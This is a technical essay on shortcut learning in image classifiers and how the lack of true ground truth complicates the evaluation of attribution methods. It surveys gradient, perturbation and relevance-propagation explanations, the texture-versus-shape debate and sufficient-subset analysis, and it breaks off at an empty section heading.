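# Shortcut learning and the validity of ground truth for neural network explanations

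## Explanations, shortcuts and what counts as ground truth

Explanation methods for neural networks aim to show which parts of an input a trained network used for a prediction. A network computes its output from a very large number of learned weights, and people can't tell directly from those weights why it made a prediction. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, and scientists and doctors use them to decide how much to trust it. These uses depend on the explanation being correct, which is difficult to check even for very simple networks.

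Suppose a neural network sorts pictures into squares and circles and labels every test picture correctly. People label these pictures by a classification rule, the condition "the image contains a square". The network may do something close to that by using the whole outline, or it may respond only to straight edges, which circles lack, or to a single corner. Each of these strategies gives 100% accuracy on the same pictures, so we can't tell from accuracy which one the network uses. A corner is a local cue, which is a pattern in a small part of the input whose presence agrees with the classification rule on the available data.

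### How attribution maps work

An attribution map explains one prediction by scoring how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, an edge in a graph) contributed to it. For images, the scores form a heatmap. Several families of methods produce attribution maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the scores relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black picture.

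Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel scores highly if a tiny change to it would move the output. They can miss features that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero and the only input gets no credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. If $F$ is the network's output and $z(t) = b + t(x - b)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, feature $i$ gets the score

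$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\, dt,$$

where $\partial_i F$ is the gradient with respect to that feature.

For the small network above this comes to 1, the full change in output. In general the scores sum to $F(x) - F(b)$.

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time with a neutral value and records how far the class score falls. It needs no access to the network's internals.

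*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also alters the input. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections and runs the network on each altered picture. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to pictures close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, over all possible orders of adding the features. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ evaluations, so practical versions for large networks use sampling or other approximations.

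Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose feature maps still keep a rough spatial layout. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the maps together, drops negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical map sizes of 7×7 or 14×14 cells for a 224×224 image, so each cell is 32 or 16 pixels across, and a corner may share its cell with much of the adjoining edges.

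Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides the share it receives among its inputs according to how much each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

These methods often disagree, and they can do so even when none of them has failed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each input a score of one half. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the second input gets the whole score, because only that input has changed. Each result is correct for its baseline. The differences are substantial in larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction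 was below 0.5. Someone with two conflicting heatmaps of a square therefore needs an outside standard to choose between them.

### Shortcuts

The worry that a right answer may rest on the wrong evidence predates computers. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s, was responding to small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the machine version through a taxonomy of decision rules, where a decision rule is any relationship between inputs and outputs that a network might implement. They begin with all possible rules, most of which solve nothing, and narrow the set in steps:

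1. Some rules give the right output on the training data. Those that then fail on fresh examples from the same source rely on overfitting features.
2. Some rules also succeed on fresh examples from the same source, which the field calls an i.i.d. test set (independent and identically distributed). Most benchmarks stop here.
3. Among the rules that pass, shortcuts fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, called out-of-distribution data. The intended solution still works there.

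In a toy example similar to the one with squares and circles, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it guessed at random when the positions changed, because it had learned location. It could also have learned to count white pixels, since the moons were smaller, or to use shape, as a person would. No test with the original layout can distinguish these rules, and which of them is the intended one "is clearly in the eye of the beholder". Networks tend to learn whichever predictive pattern is easiest.

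The corner of a square is harder to classify under this scheme. A corner detector can tell ordinary squares from circles whatever their size, position or colour, but it fails on a square with rounded corners or a circle with a stray right angle beside it. Whether the corner is a shortcut depends on whether a fair test should include such pictures.

Definitions of a shortcut also differ. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* uses failure under changed conditions as the criterion. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a shortcut as reliance on input features that are not relevant to the task. Corners are surely relevant to being a square, so a network that uses only one corner has not taken a shortcut by the survey's definition. For testing explanations, whether this counts as a shortcut matters less than the fact that the network ignores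 most of the square.

### Cues outside the object and cues inside it

The best-known shortcuts lie outside the object being classified. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. For some horse pictures, the LRP heatmaps centred on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a second model, a deep neural network whose heatmap covered the horse and rider.

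Text datasets can also contain source tags. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

In cases like these, a mask of the object helps reveal the shortcut. If the heatmap highlights the tag and the mask covers the horse, the mismatch is clear, and a person can inspect the tag. Current test sets still follow this pattern. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adds a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background that correlates with the label, or a colour cast over the full image. The reference explanation is the mask of the foreground object. The square and the background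 lie outside that mask, and none of the three cues is part of the garment.

Other cues belong to the object itself, such as a corner of a square or a patch of an otter's fur. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that predict "guitar" with high certainty for an abstract pattern, apparently because they had learned to detect something like strings or a curved body. Work on spurious features usually counts such parts as legitimate evidence. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study that sorts the visual features used by image classifiers, defines core attributes as those that are always part of the object and spurious ones as those that only tend to occur with it, so limbs are a core feature of dogs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) builds on the same framework and gives fur as a core feature of otters. This division is useful for finding misleading backgrounds, but it does not flag a network that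 identifies otters from a small patch of fur.

Such a cue makes explanations harder to evaluate, because it lies inside the object mask. Suppose the network uses one corner of the square and the heatmap correctly marks that corner. All of the highlighted pixels lie inside the mask, so nothing looks suspicious, yet most of the mask stays dark. The heatmap would look the same if the network used the whole square and the method missed three quarters of it. A poor method that spreads its scores over the entire square, even though the network uses only the corner, would look excellent. Editing the image also helps less than it did with the horses. Removing the source tag leaves the horse intact, but removing the corners arguably means the shape is no longer a square, so a change in the prediction is hard to interpret.

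### Two kinds of ground truth

A ground-truth mask is the set of input features against which a researcher scores an attribution map. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out that "ground truth" can be defined by either the process that generated the data or the trained model. The designed ground truth consists of the features that the dataset's maker intended to determine the label, such as the square in a picture of a square. The model ground truth consists of the features that actually influence the trained model's prediction, including any that should not. If a network uses one corner, its model ground truth is a handful of pixels. Two networks trained on the same pictures therefore share a designed ground truth but can have quite different model ground truths. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues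 adopt the model-based definition, though not everyone agrees it is the right standard.

Researchers who use designed masks sometimes acknowledge that a model may not use everything inside them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a benchmark of small images in which a tetromino (a figure made of four joined squares) on a noisy background determines the class. The mask consists of the tetromino's pixels, but the dataset description notes that a model may rely on only a subset of them, "which is equally valid". *ShapBPT* (2026), which tests an attribution method on photographs, lists as a limitation that the model may classify an object from partial details.

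The corresponding distinction for explanations is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility for how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier whose positive training X-rays all carry a small cross at the bottom. A heatmap that marks the cross is faithful, but users will call it bad. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may do more damage. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

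They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out labels people provide in advance, because these carry expectations about what the model ought to do. A mask drawn around a square is such a label, so scoring a heatmap against it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, unless the network happens to use the whole square.

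### The circularity

Measuring faithfulness directly would require knowing the model ground truth, which is unknown for most networks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers instead use proxies, each with its own assumptions, because they cannot observe the decision process. One common proxy is to delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the prediction changes. Different proxies can rank the same explanations differently, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that the choice of criterion then partly determines which explanation is judged most faithful.

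People want explanations to help them discover shortcuts they did not know about, like the source tag on the horses, but to test an explanation method they need networks whose evidence they already know. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017. They considered altering the top-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in the output, and also measuring how much of the attribution lay inside boxes that people had drawn around objects. In every test they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the unnatural altered images, a flaw in the network or a flaw in the attribution method. They turned to axioms instead. One of these requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Axioms can rule out attribution methods, but they cannot show whether a particular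 network uses a shortcut.

Synthetic data seem to provide a ground truth for explanations, since the designer controls what determines the label. The usual argument is that a network that is almost always right must use the evidence the designer put there. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network on 450,000 images of square and circular frames to decide which kind covered more area. It reached slightly above 99% accuracy on test images. They treated every pixel of every frame as part of the true explanation, and argued that this is fair only when the network has learned the task almost perfectly. The task partly supports this choice, because every pixel of a frame adds to its area, but a network could also estimate the area from the distance between two corners.

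The argument is weaker when the task is only to recognise a shape. Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, filled and empty, on busy backgrounds drawn from the same distribution for all six classes. Their networks reached around 99% accuracy, so they reasonably conclude that the shape, not the background, drives the classification. They then assume that the networks' decision regions match the full mask of the shape, but the shared backgrounds don't support this assumption. A small window at the right place on the outline shows whether there is a right angle, another angle or a curve, and whether the inside is filled. As long as no triangle has a right angle, that is enough to distinguish all six classes.

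## Why training settles for a local cue

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. For training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss of a network $f$ is

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for one example. The network enters this formula only through its outputs on the training examples.

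Let $R$ be the classification rule, so that $y_i = R(x_i)$, and let $c(x)$ be a local cue that equals 1 if the picture has a right-angled corner and 0 if it does not. With plain squares and circles, $c(x_i) = R(x_i)$ for every training example. A network that computes $c$ therefore has the same outputs on the training set as one that computes $R$, so $L(c) = L(R)$. Training or testing on more pictures of the same kind doesn't distinguish the two networks, because they differ only on pictures where $c(x) \neq R(x)$, and the data contain none. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one rule equally well.

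Often the cue fits the training data almost as well as the rule does. If the two disagree on 1% of examples, a network that uses the cue still reaches 99% accuracy. When many different models fit the same data about equally well, statisticians call it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested what a network learns when the background perfectly predicts the class. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and fine-tuned ResNet18, a standard image network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. In one version, every landbird in the training set appeared on land and every waterbird on water. The network then recognised 99% of landbirds on land and 94% of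 waterbirds on water, but only 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. It had mostly learned the background, but also something about the birds, since a pure background detector would have scored close to zero on the mismatched pictures. When 5% of each class had the opposite background in training, accuracy on the mismatched pictures rose to 78% for landbirds and 46% for waterbirds. With an even split, it was 98% and 84%.

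### What breaks the tie

The loss is the same for both rules, so it can't explain why the network favoured the background. One answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before complicated ones. "Simple" is hard to define for a network, so it helps to separate how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it from the input. A large, high-contrast feature is more available than a faint one that depends on many distant pixels.

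Availability matters because a feature that the network learns early removes the reason to learn others. This is known as gradient starvation, and a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a cue $c$ and a second feature $s$, say the whole outline, both match the label on every example, with all three coded as +1 or −1. The cue enters the model with strength 2 and the outline with strength 1, so a linear model computes $f = 2w_c c + w_s s$. Its margin, the output multiplied by the correct label, is $m = 2w_c + w_s$. Under the common logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

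$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = 2g, \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

Both rates contain the same factor $g$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.007 when the margin reaches 5, so learning has almost stopped by then. If both weights start at zero, the cue supplies 80% of the margin and the outline 20%.

A second layer makes the imbalance much larger. Each feature's effective weight is then the product of two weights and grows in proportion to its current size, so an early lead widens. Suppose the two weights in each product are equal and both products start at 0.001. When the outline's product reaches 0.05, the cue's has reached 2.5, and the cue supplies 99% of the margin even though the outline predicts the label just as well. Examples on which the cue points to the wrong label counteract this. They have a negative margin and therefore a large $g$, so they keep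 pushing the weights towards the outline. This fits the large effect of the 5% of mismatched birds.

Early in training, a cue's availability can outweigh how well it predicts the label. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the digits coloured red or green. The digit always determined the label, while the colour matched the label only 90% of the time. But colour accounted for about 25% of the variance in the pixels, against 17% for the digit group. The network learned colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later.

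Li and colleagues explain this with a model in which the training examples are players in a game. An example's strategy is the direction in which its gradient pushes the weights, strengthening either a part of the network that detects the core feature (here the digit) or a part that detects the shortcut (the colour). The payoff is the fall in that example's loss after an update, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. The game has two equilibria, one in which all examples push towards the core feature and one in which all push towards the shortcut.

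The equilibrium that training reaches depends on how random its updates are. Under the model's assumptions, training settles on the shortcut if each update averages over the full dataset, and on the core feature if each update uses a small random batch. The model also predicts that noise in the data strengthens the shortcut. In an experiment with the coloured digits, both kinds of training reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but the examples' gradients still clustered by colour after full-dataset training and clustered by digit after small-batch training. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full-dataset training and 98.1% with small batches, a small difference on one simple dataset. The theory assumes that separate groups of neurons handle the two features. Li and colleagues found some support for this in their own network, where three of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer were enough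 for the digit task and one other neuron was enough for the colour task.

This account doesn't cover a corner that always agrees with the rule. Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that takes the same value on two inputs exactly when their labels match, and they prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut. If the dataset has only plain squares and circles, the corner and the whole square both meet this definition. Escaping the shortcut also depends on training examples that colour misclassifies, and the corner misclassifies none. Small batches therefore give no reason to expect the network to move from the corner to the whole square.

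The network's architecture also affects which cue it learns. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each neuron in an early layer responds to a small window of the image, and neurons in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger windows. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. A corner fits in an early neuron's receptive field, but a large square may fit only in a late neuron's, or in none.

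Zhang and Mazurowski (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, tested this with networks that mark the pixels belonging to a target object. Each synthetic picture contained a polygon of the target shape and usually a second polygon of another shape. When shape was the only way to identify the target, the networks learned it. Their overlap with the correct region (1 is perfect) was 0.99 on ordinary pictures and 0.97 with unfamiliar textures, but only 0.03 when the target was rotated or flipped. When the target also had characteristic textures, the overlap was again 0.99 on ordinary pictures, but it fell to 0.29 with unfamiliar textures and only to 0.90 when the target was rotated or flipped. The networks also relied much less on shape when the objects were larger than the networks' receptive fields.

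So the same kind of network can learn a global shape, and does when nothing easier is available. Zhang and Mazurowski also found that networks given several easy features tended to learn them together, which suggests that starvation is rarely complete when features are similarly available.

### Images that follow a known rule

In photographs, it is hard to measure how difficult a pattern is or how much of the image contains it. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, controlled both by generating images with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each in one of a few states, with a rule that computes every cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. They started from a random row of 224 cells, applied one rule 223 times and stacked the rows into a square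 image. For each image they made a control by shuffling its pixels, which keeps the proportion of each state but destroys the local pattern. A network had to distinguish the automaton's images from the controls.

Three CNNs, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, were trained starting from ImageNet weights. Some runs trained only the final layers, and others trained the whole network. A rule's difficulty was measured as $S = (1 + k)\ln n_s$, where $n_s$ is the number of states and $k$ the number of neighbours. The simplest rules, with two states and two neighbours, have $S = 3 \ln 2 \approx 2.08$. The networks learned simple rules almost perfectly but began to fail as $S$ approached 10, where performance dropped sharply to chance. Training the whole network moved this drop to somewhat harder rules but did not remove it.

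Lei and colleagues next tested how much of the image the networks needed by shuffling all the pixels outside a central square. For rules with $S = 2.08$, accuracy hardly fell until the square had almost vanished. For harder rules with $S = 7.62$, it fell steadily as the square shrank.

With the simple rules, a network loses almost no accuracy by checking only a small patch of the image. A 224×224 image contains about 50,000 places where three neighbouring cells determine the cell below. If a rule produces both states equally often, a shuffled image matches it at any one place about half the time, and at all of twenty places about once in a million images. The full image therefore contains redundant evidence, meaning many separate sets of pixels that are each enough to give the label.

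Lei and colleagues then made the patterns compete by joining two automaton images side by side, each following its own rule. They made controls by shuffling each side separately, so either side was enough to solve the task. In one version each rule filled half the image, and in another the split was 80:20. They paired 18 difficulty levels in opposite order, so the left rule became harder as the right rule became easier.

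GoogleNet's accuracy followed what Lei and colleagues expected for the easier rule alone, whichever side of the image that rule was on and even when it covered only a fifth of the image. VGG19 and ResNet18 behaved similarly, as did networks trained on images split horizontally. When both rules were moderately difficult, accuracy was lower than for the easier rule alone, especially if the easier rule covered less of the image. They conclude that the simplest strongly predictive patterns are "unavoidable attractors of the training dynamics".

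The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In every pair, the harder rule had $S$ of at least 9.89, close to or above the point where the networks began to fail on single rules. The competition was therefore mostly between a pattern the network could learn and one it could hardly learn. The results do show that a network will find an easy pattern in a small part of an image. Showing that it ignores a second pattern it could also have learned would require two easy rules and test images with only one side intact.

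Lei and colleagues also used automaton images to test attribution methods. They divided smaller images into quadrants, left one intact, shuffled the rows in another and the columns in a third, and shuffled everything in the last. They expected a good method to give the most importance to the intact quadrant and the least to the fully shuffled one. They also expected it to rank shuffled rows above shuffled columns, because the automaton updates a whole row at once. The networks still reached almost 100% accuracy.

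With the quadrants in fixed positions, all the gradient-based methods except deconvolution passed this check on VGG19. Several gave the intact quadrant about five times the importance of the fully shuffled one. On fully retrained GoogleNet and ResNet18 models, only two methods passed. Occlusion, LIME and feature permutation, which change the input, failed. Results were worse when the quadrants changed position from image to image, and deconvolution then did no better than chance. Lei and colleagues also found that VGG19 with only its final layers retrained had a built-in bias toward the top left corner. The intact quadrant was in that corner in the fixed version, so the bias may have raised some of the earlier scores.

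It is unclear how much of this is due to the methods. Occlusion covered strips of just three pixels, and with so much redundant evidence, hiding one strip may barely change the network's output, wherever the strip is. When the positions varied, the partly shuffled quadrants received little importance. Lei and colleagues thought it more likely that the networks had not used those quadrants than that the methods were too insensitive. If so, the expected order of the four quadrants was a designed ground truth that the networks did not follow. The differences between architectures could likewise arise because the networks use different parts of the image.

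### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what CNNs pick up from photographs is that they rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a second. People shown a cat with elephant skin mostly answered "cat", while CNNs mostly answered "elephant". They also found that training on suitable images could shift a CNN towards shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting shape and texture learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, so the preference for texture does not come from an inability to learn shape.

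Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result. They object that the transferred textures also contain colour and pieces of contour, and that style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so the image contains more evidence for the texture class. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. More generally, testing a network with conflicting cues doesn't measure how much it depends on each cue in an ordinary picture.

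Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested the networks and 20 people on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and colour by converting to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP ViT is a transformer (an architecture without convolution's small windows) trained on captioned images.

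| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Local shape mattered most to every network here, and ResNet50 with basic training relied on it by far the most. The same architecture did much better with modern training, so Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that this reliance is a fixed property of CNNs. Reliance also varied by field, with networks for medical images depending more on colour and networks for satellite images more on texture.

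Shuffling 36 tiles, however, may do more damage to a picture than smoothing its surfaces. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this by using a fixed set of hand-designed image features to measure how much each alteration reduced the separation between categories. When they compared alterations with similar damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from removing texture than from disrupting shape, the opposite of the earlier result. But they also changed the alterations. They removed texture by blurring the pictures, which softens contours too, and disrupted shape by warping them smoothly. The warp leaves neighbouring parts joined, so it is a much weaker test of the local shape that Burgert and colleagues had in mind.

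Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the usual score for images with conflicting cues only counts answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right therefore has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When Kim and colleagues allowed any of the CNNs' labels as an answer, 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. Most matched neither, so a "preference" for texture describes a minority of the answers.

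In the ICML position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends the texture account and criticises both designs. Like Burgert and colleagues, Kayyam objects to texture in the background of the conflict images. Kayyam also objects that suppression never fully removes a cue, so the network may still be using what remains. Burgert and colleagues concede this, and also that shuffling tiles adds artificial block edges.

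Kayyam's own experiment, which is close to the example of squares and circles, used 28×28 pictures of shapes at random sizes and positions on a plain background. Every training square contained a striped grating and every training circle a dotted texture, so either shape or texture was enough to give the label. Kayyam tested a CNN, a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (which has no built-in spatial structure), and a CNN modified so that fewer neurons are active at once. All four were almost perfect when the cues agreed, but accuracy collapsed when Kayyam swapped the textures, because the predictions followed texture. Accuracy was also higher with texture alone than with shape alone. The modified CNN used shape more, but this improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard image datasets.

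The experiment is good evidence that networks rely on texture when both cues predict the label perfectly, but weaker evidence for Kayyam's conclusion that the bias comes from convolution itself and that only new architectures will remove it. The perceptron has no small receptive fields, yet it also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the full explanation. A simpler explanation is that texture was more available than shape in these pictures. The texture-only test also filled the whole image with the pattern to avoid revealing a shape, so the networks saw more texture than they had in training.

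The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes apparent shape bias to "reliance on local fragments", which is much the same thing as what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy after they cut the images into nine tiles and shuffled them, so it can't have depended heavily on global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests global shape more cleanly, using pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other, so a network can tell the two pictures apart only by the arrangement of the patches.

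### Edges and corners

The local cue for a square need not be its corner. Tang and Ley (2023), in *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, tested a closely related question. They trained networks to name outlines of regular polygons with three to eight sides, drawn at random positions, sizes and rotations. The networks scored above 99.7% on complete shapes. Tang and Ley then tested them, without further training, on outlines with between 10% and 70% erased, either around the corners or around the middle of each edge.

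ResNet18, ResNet50 and MLP-Mixer, a network without convolution's usual windows, generally did worse when the middles of the edges were missing than when the corners were. A vision transformer did about equally badly in both cases. ResNet18 with ImageNet weights averaged 91% accuracy over the six shapes when 30% of the outline was erased around the corners, and 60% when 30% was erased from the edges. For squares alone, the figures were 96% and 68%. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Irving Biederman, by contrast, missing corners hurt people's recognition more. The comparison with polygons is loose, though, because Biederman used brief views of line drawings of everyday objects.

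Tang and Ley conclude that the networks rely more on edges than on corners, but the averages hide large differences between shapes. With 30% of the outline missing from the edges, ResNet18 recognised every octagon but less than 1% of hexagons and heptagons, which suggests that it classified many damaged shapes as octagons. With heavier damage, the networks tended to give the same answer for every shape. Some of the measured reliance therefore reflects which answer a network defaults to when a picture is unfamiliar.

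Still, the result counts against a pure corner detector, which could not have recognised 96% of squares with damaged corners. It also limits how local the cue can be, because the middle of an edge is a straight line that looks the same in every polygon. To tell a square from a pentagon without using corners, a network has to compare at least two edges, for example by their directions on either side of a gap. But one straight edge would be enough to tell a square from a circle. The evidence a network needs depends on which other classes it has to rule out, so a person who guesses it from the picture alone may well guess wrong.

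### When a partial cue is an error

Kayyam accepts that networks prefer features that are easy to extract but says they are "not 'cheating'", since they behave as their architecture, objective and training dictate. This fairly describes how the behaviour arises, but whether it is a mistake depends on where people will use the network. For a network that computes the cue $c$, the error rate in use is the probability that $c(x) \neq R(x)$ on the pictures it will be given. If that probability is zero, the cue is just an easier way to get the same answers as $R$.

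A water background is a wrong cue for waterbirds, because ducks also stand on grass. The surface pattern of a field in a satellite image may be an acceptable cue, since texture is much of what distinguishes a field from a residential area. The right-angled corner falls between these cases because it works until someone adds a right-angled triangle or a long rectangle to the class that contains the circles.

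A cue that matches the rule on every complete object can still fail when part of the object is hidden. If the network uses only one corner and a hand covers it, the network may misclassify a square that a person would recognize. A network that used all four corners could classify it correctly.

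## How much of an input a network needs, and what its explanation can show

The simplest way to learn how much of a picture a network needs is to cover part of the picture and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers either keep a set of pixels and cover everything else, or cover that set and keep everything else. The two tests can give quite different results for the same network and the same pixels.

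### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Let $f(x)$ be the network's confidence in the class it predicts for the input $x$. Let $x_S$ be the same input with only the features in $S$ left visible and every other feature replaced by a neutral value, such as its average over the dataset. Then $S$ is a sufficient subset if

$$f(x_S) \geq \tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for minimal sufficient subsets, meaning that no smaller set inside them is also sufficient. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes explanations of this kind, which name a set of features, from additive ones such as attribution maps, which score every feature.

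Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add two definitions. A set of pixels is necessary if covering it, with the rest of the picture visible, changes the predicted class. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary. They look for a minimal set in each case.

Suppose a network classifies an image as a square whenever it detects at least one right-angled corner. In a picture of a square, each of the four corners is then a sufficient set. No single corner is necessary, because the other three remain if it is removed, so the only necessary set contains all four. If a second network requires all four corners, the only sufficient set contains all four, and each corner is a necessary set. The complete explanation contains four corners in both cases. A heatmap that marks one corner may therefore correctly show a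 sufficient set for the first network and a necessary set for the second, although it omits three corners that both networks use.

### How backward selection works

An input with $p$ features has $2^p$ subsets, far too many to test. Carter, Mueller and colleagues use a shortcut called backward selection, which has four steps:

1. Start with the full input. Cover each visible feature in turn and record the network's confidence.
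2. Permanently cover the feature whose removal leaves the confidence highest. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until every feature is covered, keeping a list of the order.
3. Start from the fully covered input and restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the one covered last. Stop when the confidence reaches $\tau$. The visible features are a sufficient subset.
4. Cover that subset in the original input and repeat the search on the remaining features. Stop when they can no longer reach $\tau$ together.

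The search continues after the confidence first falls below $\tau$ because the confidence may rise again as more features are covered. In each subset it finds, covering any single feature brings the confidence below $\tau$, but the search may miss a smaller subset. Features that the network ignores never appear in the result. The search returns nothing if the network already assigns the predicted class to the fully covered input.

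Step 4 matters when the input contains redundant evidence. The procedure returns two groups of features as separate subsets if either is enough on its own, and as one subset if the network needs both. Many later studies stop after step 3 and report one subset per picture.

For a picture of 299×299 pixels, a full search for one sufficient subset of pixels takes about 4 billion runs of the network. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) made the search practical by using the gradient to rank the visible pixels and covering 100 of them at a time. The subsets are still sufficient, since the method checks them by running the network on them, but they may be larger than those from the full search.

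### Five per cent of the pixels

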